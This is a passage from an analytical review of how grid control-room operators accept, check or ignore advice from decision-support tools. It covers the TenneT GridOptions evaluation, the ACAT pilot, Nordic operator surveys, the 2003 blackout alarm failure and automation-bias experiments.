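Developers often predict how operators will react. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect real savings to be smaller than simulated ones, partly because operators may avoid switching actions that bring little benefit. Zetto and colleagues expect post-hoc attribution to help turn an opaque agent into a trusted tool. Both predictions are plausible, but neither group tested its prediction with operators. Marchesini and colleagues have better grounds for saying that operators prefer the starting layout, since their co-authors work at RTE, 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO, but they don't report how many operators they asked or how strong the preference is.

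According to Bessa, AI4REALNET's software includes both learning agents and failure alarms, so operators could eventually try them together. So far, the direct evidence on how operators respond to computer-generated switching plans comes from TenneT. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a tool there that finds plans by optimisation rather than reinforcement learning.

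## What happened when TenneT operators used an AI tool for congestion?

GridOptions, TenneT's congestion tool, proposes switching plans for the next 24 hours and is one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) evaluated it there with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators completed nearly all the tasks without help and had moderate trust in AI tools. The three who rated the tool's usability found it very easy to use. But the evaluation included no poor plans, so it did not test whether the operators would notice one.

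### How GridOptions finds its plans

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at TenneT, describe the tool's first version in *C2 - GridOptions Tool*. It covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where cheap land has attracted solar parks and operators face new flow patterns. Koster notes that operators have more options for switching at this voltage and fewer for redispatch. Operators check the next day's grid security the evening before, so the developers considered an hour of computing acceptable.

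A plan sets the layout of the substations for every time step of the day. The software looks for good plans in five stages:

1. It calculates line loadings for every permitted layout at every time step, with all equipment in service and after each single failure. A layout may have at most three open couplers.
2. It keeps layouts that stay within limits for long periods, so that operators don't have to switch often.
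3. It joins these layouts into plans for the whole day and looks for the best ones.
4. It selects 20 to 30 plans that differ in which substations they use.
5. It recalculates those plans in the simulator that operators already use.

The first stage uses a fast approximation called DC load flow. According to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, the approximation is typically within 1 to 2% of the full calculation, but errors can reach about 25%, so the last stage is an important check.

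In the third stage, the software scores each plan, and lower scores are better. The score is a weighted sum of line loading in normal operation, line loading after a failure, how often the layout changes, how many couplers are open, and how much switching each change requires. The best weights depend on the operator's priorities, so the software draws many sets of weights at random and finds the lowest-scoring plans for each set.

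A simplified, invented example has two layouts. In layout A all couplers are closed, and the highest line loading after a failure is 80% in the morning, 112% at midday and 85% in the evening. In layout B one coupler is open, and the figures are 88%, 93% and 90%. Layout A is unusable at midday, which leaves four plans. Their cost is the sum of the three loadings plus a weight for each change of layout during the day:

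| Morning, midday, evening | Sum of loadings | Changes | Cost if weight is 2 | Cost if weight is 6 | Cost if weight is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 258 | 2 | **262** | 270 | 278 |
| A, B, B | 263 | 1 | 265 | **269** | 273 |
| B, B, A | 266 | 1 | 268 | 272 | 276 |
| B, B, B | 271 | 0 | 271 | 271 | **271** |

Each weight produces a different winner. GridOptions would offer the operator all three winners and leave the choice to her.

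None of these stages uses machine learning, which the developers mention only as a possible way to speed up the search. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) also describes the tool as relying on fast load-flow calculations. A bad plan is therefore more likely to come from a wrong forecast or grid model than from a neural network that has learned the wrong pattern. Operators' trust in GridOptions may not carry over to tools that use machine learning.

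Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. They left a detailed analysis of many congested days for a later article.

In the first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which the developers would update about once a month after discussing new plans with the operators. Each day the software only recalculated how the plans on the list would perform. The full search took too long to produce a new set every evening, and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. With a fixed list, operators could get to know the plans well, but on an unusual day the best plan might not be on it.

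### From a forecast overload to the switching steps

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues recorded three operators using GridOptions and divided their work into 20 steps. The operator first decides to analyse the next day's congestion, then opens the tool and chooses the day and the version of the data.

She then looks at the default plan, which keeps all couplers closed, as operators prefer. For each time step, a table shows the number of substations to change, the number of open couplers, and the highest line loading, both with all equipment in service and after a single failure. Yellow and red mark loadings above the warning thresholds. She finds the overloaded hours and opens a more detailed table to see which lines are affected and how badly.

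If she decides the grid needs a remedial action, she adds alternative plans to the first table and compares them. In an example from the 2024 paper, the default plan has overloads in many hours, and an alternative removes all but one of them by changing two substations in the morning. The lower loadings are evidence for the alternative, and the extra switching and open couplers are evidence against it. She then picks the plan she thinks is best and checks its line loadings in the same detailed table.

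Finally, she opens a drawing of each substation that shows which switches to change. The drawings use the same symbols as her control system. The operators sometimes skipped this step because they already knew the switching actions.

In these 20 steps, the operator never checks the forecast against another source. Koster saw TenneT operators make such checks routinely, so they may do it on other screens. The data chosen at the start determines what every later table shows, so if an operator loaded an outdated forecast, the tables would be consistent with one another but wrong.

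### What the evaluation measured

The researchers held the sessions in the control room with one operator at a time. In the first round, all eight operators filled in a trust questionnaire and worked through 11 small tasks. In the second, the researchers recorded three of the operators carrying out a few broader tasks. These three then filled in standard workload and usability questionnaires.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
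|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the path the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Similarity between operators' paths | 99.3 | 3 |

None of the eight operators failed a task. Four completed all the small tasks without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

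The researchers devised the last two scores in the table. They show that the three operators used the tool in almost the same way, as its designers had intended. That is a good sign for the screen design, although the tool offers few other ways to work, since after choosing the data an operator can only select different views of results the software has already calculated. A high score also doesn't mean that the intended steps include every check an operator should make.

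The three operators agreed least with the usability statement that the tool was well integrated, rating it 3 or 4 out of 5. Their average usability score was 91.7, which means they were 10 rating points short of a perfect result in total, and four or five of those points came from this statement. The reason may be that operators have to move between many separate systems, as Koster describes.

The workload score of zero is surprisingly low. If it is a plain average, all 18 answers (six from each operator) must have been the most favourable possible. A single answer one step worse would have raised the score to about 0.6. The researchers want to use these results as a baseline for later versions, but no later version could improve on this workload score.

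The paper also gives a standard deviation for each average, but some of these can't be right. Four of the eight operators had perfect task scores, so the other four must have averaged 80 for the overall average to be 90. That makes the standard deviation at least 10, but the paper gives 6.1. The standard deviation for trust may be equally unreliable. It is only 2.0, which would suggest that the operators largely agreed.

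### Moderate trust in a tool that is easy to use

The trust questionnaire covered operators' familiarity with AI decision-support tools, their general confidence in them, and whether they would accept one for daily use. The score of 69.2 therefore partly reflects their attitude to AI in general.

The operators weren't very familiar with AI tools and were neutral about relying on AI. They differed in how much transparency they needed. They were positive about AI's potential to support their work, even though Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues describe them as a rather conservative group.

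Operators can find a tool excellent to use and still trust it only moderately, because a table of line loadings can be clear even when they doubt the forecast behind it. This combination may even help them check a plan, since they can find the evidence easily and don't assume that it is right. But it could also mean that operators like the screen and rarely act on what it shows.

The evaluation didn't measure how often the plans work as predicted, so it can't show whether the operators' trust is too high or too low. The trust score could also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the plans. For example, if low familiarity with AI lowers the score, trust would appear to rise as operators got used to such tools. The researchers measured trust only once, so they say it remains an open question whether using GridOptions changed it.

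### Why the results may be too favourable

The researchers chose two of the three operators in the second round for their very good results on the small tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the later measurements. They added a third operator with weaker results as a check. This is reasonable for studying practised users, but it means that at most one of the four operators who had needed help rated the tool's usability. If the five operators who weren't asked had given it 70, the average for all eight would have been 78.

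Viebahn, who works for TenneT, is the first author of both the 2024 paper and the evaluation, so one of the tool's developers helped evaluate it with colleagues. TenneT's operators also took part throughout its development. That probably made the tool better, but people who helped shape a tool may judge it more kindly than newcomers would.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues acknowledge that no task included a less than ideal plan, which is the evaluation's most important limitation. They also acknowledge that stress or a high workload might have changed the results. The evaluation therefore shows that these operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they rely on it when they should.

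The 2024 paper suggests what a realistic bad plan might look like. The first version of GridOptions didn't consider differences in voltage and phase angle (the timing of an alternating voltage) when it chose plans. Operators may not be able to switch a coupler if the difference across it is too large, so a plan could look good in the tables but be impossible to carry out. The developers also write that the forecasts usually contain errors, and they want to check the plans afterwards against real measurements. Researchers could give operators a plan with one of these faults, or load the previous day's forecast, and count how many notice.

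### After the evaluation

In October 2025, Koster still described GridOptions as being in early development. Koster watched a TenneT operator deal with an unexpected overload without using GridOptions. The tool probably couldn't have helped, because it calculates its plans from forecasts, and the forecast showed no congestion.

Neither the 2024 paper nor the evaluation reports how often operators open GridOptions or carry out its plans. Those figures would show whether moderate trust leads to regular use, especially if TenneT also recorded why operators rejected plans.

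TenneT has since deployed an in-house platform that runs standard security calculations at least ten times as fast as before, according to *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) in the trade publication DataCentreNews UK. If TenneT used this platform for GridOptions, it might be able to replace the fixed shortlist with new plans every day. Operators would still need time to understand plans they hadn't seen before.

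Other companies' tools are also at an early stage. NESO interviewed nine transmission companies and six software suppliers and found no tool of this kind that was fully integrated into a company's systems. In most cases, a support team runs the software and advises the operators, whereas TenneT's operators use GridOptions themselves. NESO also reports that operators aren't wary of AI tools that help them with their work, contrary to what people often assume, but it doesn't say how many operators this is based on.

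Two of GridOptions' developers have since helped study why operators reject switching plans. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues showed operators grid layouts and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into rules for the software. For example, a plan must not cause new congestion elsewhere, it should require little switching, and operators must coordinate it with neighbouring grids.

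## When do operators set machine recommendations aside?

A pilot study at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory provides more detail about rejected advice than the evaluation of GridOptions does. An experienced engineer tried ACAT, the experimental neural network that recommends responses to possible failures, and often ignored its advice. His reasons were mostly practical: the advice conflicted with normal procedure, took a long time to interpret, and came from a tool he hardly knew.

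Working operators give some similar reasons in questionnaires and interviews, but most of them were talking about automation in general rather than machine learning.

### One engineer's trial of ACAT

The participant in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems. He had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control-room operation, but he wasn't a working operator, and the artificial grid was new to him. He trained on the grid and the tool during the first of three part-day sessions.

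ACAT compares the current state of the grid with known stable states and works out steps to reach one of them. The neural network then checks whether those steps would cause new problems. The recommendations appeared as text on a large monitor, and the participant was free to ignore them.

The longer article by Wenskovitch and colleagues gives results for all seven scenarios. A lower action penalty means the participant intervened less in the grid. He repeated three scenarios without ACAT, and the table shows his first attempts.

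| Scenario | Minutes without ACAT | Minutes with ACAT | Action penalty without ACAT | Action penalty with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: high voltage in the north | 9.9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Easy: high voltage in the west | 7.7 | 1.7 | 77 | 296 |
| Easy: overloaded lines to the west | 7.0 | 10.5 | 568 | 491 |
| Medium: lost transformer in the south | 7.8 | 15.3 | 369 | 182 |
| Medium: risk of voltage collapse in the north | 10.1 | 12.0 | 448 | 592 |
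| Medium: voltage collapse in the west | 4.8 | 2.5 | 203 | 370 |
| Hard: possible blackout | 9.3 | 12.4 | 565 | 876 |

He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, but practice may explain much of this. He solved one of the fast cases from memory. In another, his penalty was the same as in a repeat without the tool, so he had probably reused a solution. In three of the four slow cases, he saw the scenario with ACAT first. The fourth, a lost transformer, is harder to explain because he had already solved it without ACAT and then took twice as long with it. ACAT had no statistically significant effect on completion time (p = 0.69), but with so few trials, the test could have detected only a large effect.

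His heartbeat suggested that his mental load rose slightly earlier in trials with ACAT than in trials without it. Wenskovitch and colleagues think he may have distrusted the advice and put extra effort into judging it. He rated his workload nearly the same in both conditions.

His trust ratings differed much more. In five of the seven scenarios, he rated ACAT below his operating procedures on all five constructs of the trust questionnaire. His average ratings in those scenarios were between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and between 3.0 and 3.3 for the procedures. (The shorter paper refers to six scenarios, but it counts five with lower trust and two exceptions, which also makes seven.)

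One of the exceptions was the first scenario he saw. He rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures there, so he doesn't seem to have assumed from the start that it would be inaccurate. Those ratings of ACAT dropped quickly in the next trials and then levelled off, while his faith in it and personal attachment to it started very low and rose slightly. In the other exception, his faith in the procedures was unusually low and only matched his faith in ACAT.

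The participant objected mainly that ACAT recommended load shedding, or deliberately cutting off customers, far too often. Operators treat this as a last resort. The trial's operations manual allowed it only in the most serious cases, such as when a failure would push the voltage below 90% of normal and might cause a collapse. ACAT also too rarely recommended raising generation, and it never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations. The participant managed every scenario without shedding load.

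ACAT also identified places on the grid by bus number, but operators know substations by name. He had to translate each recommendation before he could act on it, which operators wouldn't have time for in an emergency. He reported that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it.

Finally, he felt he hadn't seen enough of ACAT to judge its reliability. More information about how it worked might not have helped much. His average rating was 1.9 for the statement that he understood how ACAT would help him make decisions, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for statements about how it behaved and how to use it. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that transparency may not be enough to build trust, and that the recommendations also needed to improve.

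### Was he wrong to ignore it?

Nobody scored ACAT's recommendations as right or wrong, so the pilot can't show whether ignoring them was under-reliance. Wenskovitch and colleagues describe the participant's behaviour as "disuse", a term for rejecting what automation can do. But they also found that ACAT performed poorly, and it was at level 3 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, so ignoring much of its advice was probably reasonable.

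Scoring the advice would have been difficult anyway. A simulation may well confirm that cutting off customers brings the voltage back within limits, but an operator is right to refuse that plan if starting a generator would do the same. Researchers who counted every plan that clears the violation as correct would wrongly record the refusal as under-reliance.

ACAT may have helped in two scenarios. With the lost transformer, the participant's action penalty was half what it was without the tool, and with the overloaded lines it was 13% lower. Practice may explain part of the first result, because his penalty also fell, to 285, when he repeated that scenario without ACAT. It can't explain the second, because he used ACAT before solving that scenario on his own. In both cases, he ran extra checks on the recommendation and apparently used at least some of it, despite his low trust.

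Checking takes time, however, and this can make it reasonable to ignore even a fairly accurate tool. Suppose an operator can solve a problem alone in eight minutes and needs five minutes to interpret and check a recommendation. If it is good, she is done. If not, she still needs the eight minutes. On average, the tool saves her time only if more than 5/8 of its recommendations, or about 63%, are good. If clearer wording cut the checking to two minutes, the threshold would drop to 25%. With a tool that is right half the time, the wording would then decide whether it was worth consulting. (This leaves out the benefit of finding a better plan than her own.)

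The participant was also too confident in his own judgement at times. In one trial with ACAT, he found a plan in study mode that removed every violation. He then left out one step, switching a reactor (a device that lowers voltage), because he was sure the rest would be enough. Some violations remained, yet he gave his own performance the highest possible rating in all the scenarios. The researchers don't report whether the omitted step came from ACAT, but operators who overestimate their own plans have less reason to consider a tool's. It might help if the tool showed them which violations their plans would leave.

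### What Nordic operators think of their tools

The ACAT participant had only a few days to form an opinion, but working operators bring years of experience with other software. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. They considered automation essential but were hesitant about it, partly because they had experienced too many tools and outdated systems.

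Svensson (2025), in *Being in Control*, her thesis, gives detailed results from what appears to be the same questionnaire. She reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of operators:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automated support tools will become increasingly common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| My tasks will change as they arrive | 11 | 4 | 0 |
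| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| My current tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my current tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

None of the 15 disagreed that more automated tools would make their work more efficient, but nine were dissatisfied with the tools they had.

Operators see automation as essential largely because renewable generation makes the grid less predictable and they have less time to balance it. The Nordic electricity market is moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods. One operator who balances generation and consumption wrote that they can't do their current work by hand every 15 minutes.

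Several operators complained about how companies introduce software. One wrote that tools are "usually not fully tested and developed when put into production". Others wrote that new systems arrive without a proper introduction, that faults take too long to fix, and that users have little influence on the final product. One thought the tools were designed for a different power system and lacked good features for managing congestion. An operator who expects the same problems from a new tool may set its advice aside before finding out how good it is.

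Operators who hesitate to rely on automation may still be open to it. One operator wrote that staff double-check everything, and that in a perfect world they would calculate once and trust the process. Another thought that operators would accept more automation if it were more reliable, and described operators' frustration when complicated systems give wrong answers or stop working.

The sample may not be representative. Svensson distributed the questionnaire through a contact at each transmission company, but not every contact replied, and the companies don't disclose how many operators they employ. Operators with strong complaints may have been more likely to answer. The questions covered attitudes to tools in general, so the answers can't show how often operators reject advice. They also can't show whether dissatisfied operators reject more of it, since an operator may have to use a tool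 every day despite disliking it.

### False alarms and one screen too many

Operators also learn from alarms that waste their time. Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021), in *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations*, a presentation from the Pacific Northwest laboratory, distinguish three kinds:

- **False alarms** report an event that hasn't happened.
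- **Nuisance alarms** may be correct but are unnecessary, make too much noise, or continue after the operator has corrected the problem.
- **Cascading alarms** occur when a series of connected events each set off an alarm.

Measuring only false alarms would therefore underestimate the problem. Suppose a line trips and 20 pieces of equipment each raise a correct alarm. The false-alarm rate is zero, but the operator still has to find the one alarm that identifies the cause. One of the Nordic operators complained that the control system gives many events the same priority, making it hard to know what to react to. Operators who get used to dismissing such messages may also dismiss an important one.

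Andersen and colleagues warn that another display can do more harm than good if it adds data to monitor or takes too long to learn. A Nordic operator made a similar point about companies that introduce many new tools without considering how they work together. The three TenneT operators who rated the usability of GridOptions gave their least favourable answers on integration. Poor integration can reduce reliance because an operator under time pressure may never open a separate tool, so its advice goes unused without anyone having judged it.

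Andersen and colleagues also think users distrust new tools because developers have released too many without proper testing. These are the presenters' professional opinions, not study results. Two of them worked on the ACAT pilot, so the presentation isn't fully independent support for the pilot's findings.

### Control, skill and responsibility

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and Becejac, 2023) describes operations staff as traditionally hesitant to accept new tools. That hesitancy can't fully explain why people ignore advice. The ACAT participant was a research engineer, whom most people would expect to like new tools, but he lost trust in this one within a few trials.

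von Meier (2002), in *Occupational Cultures as a Challenge to Technological Innovation*, offers a more detailed explanation. She interviewed 71 people, mostly operators and engineers, at five American utilities and one German one. They worked on local distribution grids rather than high-voltage transmission. They discussed remote control of switches and expert systems, which were early programs for recommending or carrying out actions. Utilities were still experimenting with expert systems, so the operators' objections to them were mostly predictions.

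Many of those objections concerned information that the computer wouldn't have. For example, a repair crew that had run out of the usual wire might have used a thinner one, and an operator might know that the line can therefore carry less power when the computer doesn't. One operator estimated from 25 years of experience that a database is never more than 85% accurate and up to date. Rejecting a plan because of something the software doesn't know isn't under-reliance, since companies keep a human in the control room to do exactly that.

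Other refusals had less justification. Operators in von Meier's study trusted equipment after they had seen it work, whereas engineers were satisfied by specifications and test records. An operator might ask what would happen if a switch closed but the screen showed it as open, an error that could kill a member of a field crew. According to von Meier, the two groups would disagree even if they knew the exact probability of this fault. At one utility, an operator sent someone to a substation to work a switch by hand, although the company had been using remote control for three years. This looks like under-reliance, unless the operator had a particular reason to doubt that switch.

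Operators also worried about losing control over when to act. Most engineers welcome more ways to control the grid because they can ignore the ones they don't need, but an operator may come under pressure to use them. After one company installed remote monitoring and control, office staff called the control room to demand that operators relieve particular switches. In the second year, a supervisor told his operators to ignore these requests. The operators' motto for such situations was "When in doubt, don't touch anything." They might react the same way to a tool that keeps proposing small improvements, because every switching action is a chance to make a mistake.

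Some operators feared losing their skills, because if software makes the routine decisions, they get less practice for the day it fails. One Nordic operator expected automation to require new skills, such as finding software bugs and understanding how algorithms work, but doubted that operators wanted to learn them. Andersen and colleagues add that operators may fear that they will lose their jobs, or that needing another tool implies they aren't doing their jobs well. Von Meier warns against attributing resistance only to self-interest, because operators and engineers both want a safe and reliable grid but judge new technology differently.

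Personal responsibility also gives operators reason to be cautious. In every shift of distribution operators that von Meier interviewed, at least one person had witnessed or been partly responsible for a death or severe injury. Marot and colleagues argue that only humans can reasonably take responsibility in transmission control rooms today.

Accountability may make it safer for an operator to reject advice than to accept it. If something goes wrong after she follows an approved procedure, she can point to the procedure, but if she was following an unfamiliar recommendation, she has to explain why she believed it. Rejecting a good plan may only mean paying for some unnecessary redispatch, which may go unnoticed. So she might reject a recommendation even when she thinks it is probably right. None of these studies tested this directly, but researchers could do so by giving operators the same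 recommendations with and without a rule that approves their use.

Resistance led companies in von Meier's study to delay automation, reduce its scope or abandon it, and in one case a leading engineer blamed "attitude problems" among operations staff. The projects that participants considered most successful had considered operators' needs and concerns early in the design, although von Meier didn't measure how well those projects performed. Andersen and colleagues also report that users have a poor opinion of new tools mainly because they weren't involved early. The ACAT pilot tested its tool early with a single participant, which was enough to show that the tool should use substation names.

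## When do operators follow wrong or missing advice?

The engineer who tried ACAT ignored much of its advice, which was probably reasonable. Operators can also depend on a tool that is failing. The clearest case on a real grid is the North American blackout of August 2003, when operators in Ohio worked for almost an hour and a half without realising that their alarms had stopped.

A search of papers published since 2025 found no experiment that gave professional grid operators deliberately wrong recommendations, and TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions did not include any such recommendations. The closest experiments tested engineering students. In one of them, up to half of the students in a group followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had the data to reject it.

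### Why people stop checking

Errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing a problem because no warning came) both have a lot to do with attention. An operator can't watch everything closely, so she looks where she is most likely to find a problem, and checking a tool that is nearly always right rarely turns one up. If each check takes two minutes and one recommendation in 100 is wrong, she spends 200 minutes checking for every error she could catch. In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't prevent it.

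Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the first time a reliable aid gives incorrect advice with the first time it gives none, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They link missing advice to complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a tool that usually works.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

FirstEnergy, which ran part of the grid in northern Ohio, used an alarm program without machine learning. The program checked switch positions and compared measurements, such as voltages and line flows, with set limits. It stalled at 14:14 on 14 August 2003, and from then on a screen without new alarms no longer meant that the grid was healthy.

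| Time | Event | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls. | A log entry for 14:14 mentions lost alarms, but the operator may have written it later. |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, rings about a line that opened and reclosed at 14:27. | The operators have seen nothing at their end and don't pursue it. |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, after the main one failed at 14:41. | Computer staff restart the main server by 15:08 but don't tell the operators. The alarms stay frozen. |
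| 15:05 | A 345 kV line touches a tree and trips. | The operators don't notice. |
| 15:19 | AEP rings again to confirm the 14:27 event. | An operator replies that he has no alarms and sees no problem. |
| 15:32 | A second line trips. | The operators don't notice. |
| 15:35 | Callers from power plants and other control rooms begin to report disturbances. | The operators suspect a problem on someone else's grid. |
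| 15:41 | A third line trips. | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating. |
| 16:06 | A fourth line trips and the failures spread beyond Ohio. | The operators have not cut off any customers to relieve the lines. |

The grid met the N-1 rule until the first line tripped at 15:05. The operators then had 30 minutes to make it secure again, but they took 37 minutes to report that something was wrong with their computers. The fourth line tripped 24 minutes later. Investigators later calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that trip could have prevented the wider blackout. Fifty million people lost power, according to CBS News' *Anatomy Of A Blackout*.

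Besides failing to look, the operators rejected correct information from outside. During the second call from AEP, the operator took the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing had happened. AEP's own technician had verified the trip, yet AEP then dismissed its correct readings as a fluke. The silent alarm program may therefore have misled people at AEP too.

An operator can reasonably doubt a single report. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarms have failed, and a puzzling call from outside is 50 times as likely if they have. After one call, the chance of a failure is about 5%. After two independent calls, it is about 71%. If two operators each take one call and don't discuss it, both may sensibly dismiss a warning that they would have taken seriously together. Investigators found that FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared such clues. One worked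 across the hall from the others, and they kept separate handwritten logs.

Automation bias was only part of the problem in the 2003 blackout. Some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The control room had no wall map of the grid, and the operators had no simulator training for emergencies. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejects the alarm processor's failure as an explanation.

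One of the monitoring tools at MISO, the regional coordinator, was still running, but its grid model showed the first line in service after it had tripped. The tool therefore failed to predict that losing the second line would cause an overload. A machine-learning model that received outdated switch positions could falsely reassure operators in the same way, by showing an apparently normal result.

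### One wrong diagnosis in 19

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested what happens when a reliable aid gives wrong advice for the first time. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair.

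The students trained in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test. They then worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Three of the four groups had an automated aid during the middle three blocks. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed an extra fault. The researchers had told these students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. For most faults, they could check the diagnosis by opening two to four readings.

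| Group (14 students each) | Students who got the extra fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 (7%) |
| Aid gave a diagnosis | 6 (43%) |
| Aid also listed the actions to take | 7 (50%) |
| Aid also carried out the actions once the student confirmed | 5 (36%) |

The fault wasn't especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid did so. The differences between the three kinds of aid were small enough to be due to chance.

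Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it worked at their usual speed. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". So a record that an operator opened the right screen is weak evidence that she checked the advice.

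Despite this, the aid reduced the total number of mistakes. On the 18 faults it diagnosed correctly, students with the aid made almost no mistakes, while those without it were right 91% of the time and made about 1.6 mistakes each. On the extra fault, which it misdiagnosed, the aid added about 0.4 mistakes per student. The aid was therefore worth having unless following the wrong diagnosis was more than about 4.5 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That could easily be true in a control room, where an ordinary mistake may only cost money.

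People notice some errors. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment with an aid that recommended manoeuvres, participants were somewhat better than chance at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. They followed 75.3% of the correct recommendations and 56.6% of the wrong ones.

### When the aid disappears

In the fifth block of the life-support experiment, the researchers took the aid away. The students knew it was gone and diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block. Losing the aid did much less harm than receiving one wrong diagnosis from it. FirstEnergy's operators had also lost a tool, but they didn't know it, so they had no reason to go back to watching the grid without it.

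In the fifth block, Manzey and colleagues also found a small sign of lost skill. Students who had carried out the actions themselves became better at keeping the oxygen level within limits by hand, while those whose aid had carried out the actions became slightly worse. The difference, measured after two hours of working with the aid, was only just statistically significant. They found no loss of skill in diagnosing faults.

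This gives little reason to think that a tool like GridOptions would make operators worse at switching, because they still carry out its plans themselves. They might get worse at devising their own plans after years of choosing from a list, but a two-hour experiment can't show that.

### How experience changes checking

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 engineering students the most automated aid. Half received a wrong diagnosis for the first fault. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

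| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 44 students who had not yet seen the aid fail, 9 followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. By the researchers' test, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. An exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 5%. The effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is not strong.

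An early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. The students' trust ratings dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking hardly changed in that time. They opened 97% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. Researchers using only a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off.

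The researchers stopped the simulation right after the final fault and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but couldn't report them correctly. Three of these four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

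These students didn't become more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about prescribing errors, cites research in which more accurate automation led to more bias. Both findings may be right, since 20 correct diagnoses in an afternoon are very different from months without an error.

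Greater accuracy can be worthwhile even if it makes operators less careful. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations and operators catch eight, so they act on two. If engineers reduce the errors to two, operators will act on at most two even if they stop checking. Those two may be more serious than the earlier errors, though, if they occur in grid states the tool has rarely encountered.

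### A chemical plant with an AI assistant

Another group of experiments used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, with an AI assistant that suggested how to respond to faults. A probabilistic model identified the likely fault and the next step, and a reinforcement-learning agent calculated exact control settings. As a safeguard, the assistant showed the agent's settings only if they were within a range calculated by the probabilistic model.

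*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without the assistant, using 47 students with limited knowledge of control rooms. Those with the assistant reacted faster and dealt with critical alarms sooner, but the plant recovered about equally well in both groups. The paper contradicts itself about the assistant's effects on both overall performance and awareness of the situation.

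The researchers treated the assistant's advice as optimal, so the experiment can't show how often people would follow wrong advice. During critical alarms, participants with the assistant looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedures. That saves time when the suggestions are right, but checking the written procedures might reveal a wrong one.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe observations from a larger study in the same simulator. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and one of the four groups used the assistant. Many in that group preferred the written procedures on their screens. When the assistant and the procedures seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the assistant. Others didn't notice its suggestions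 straight away or skipped steps. The paper doesn't report how many people did each of these.

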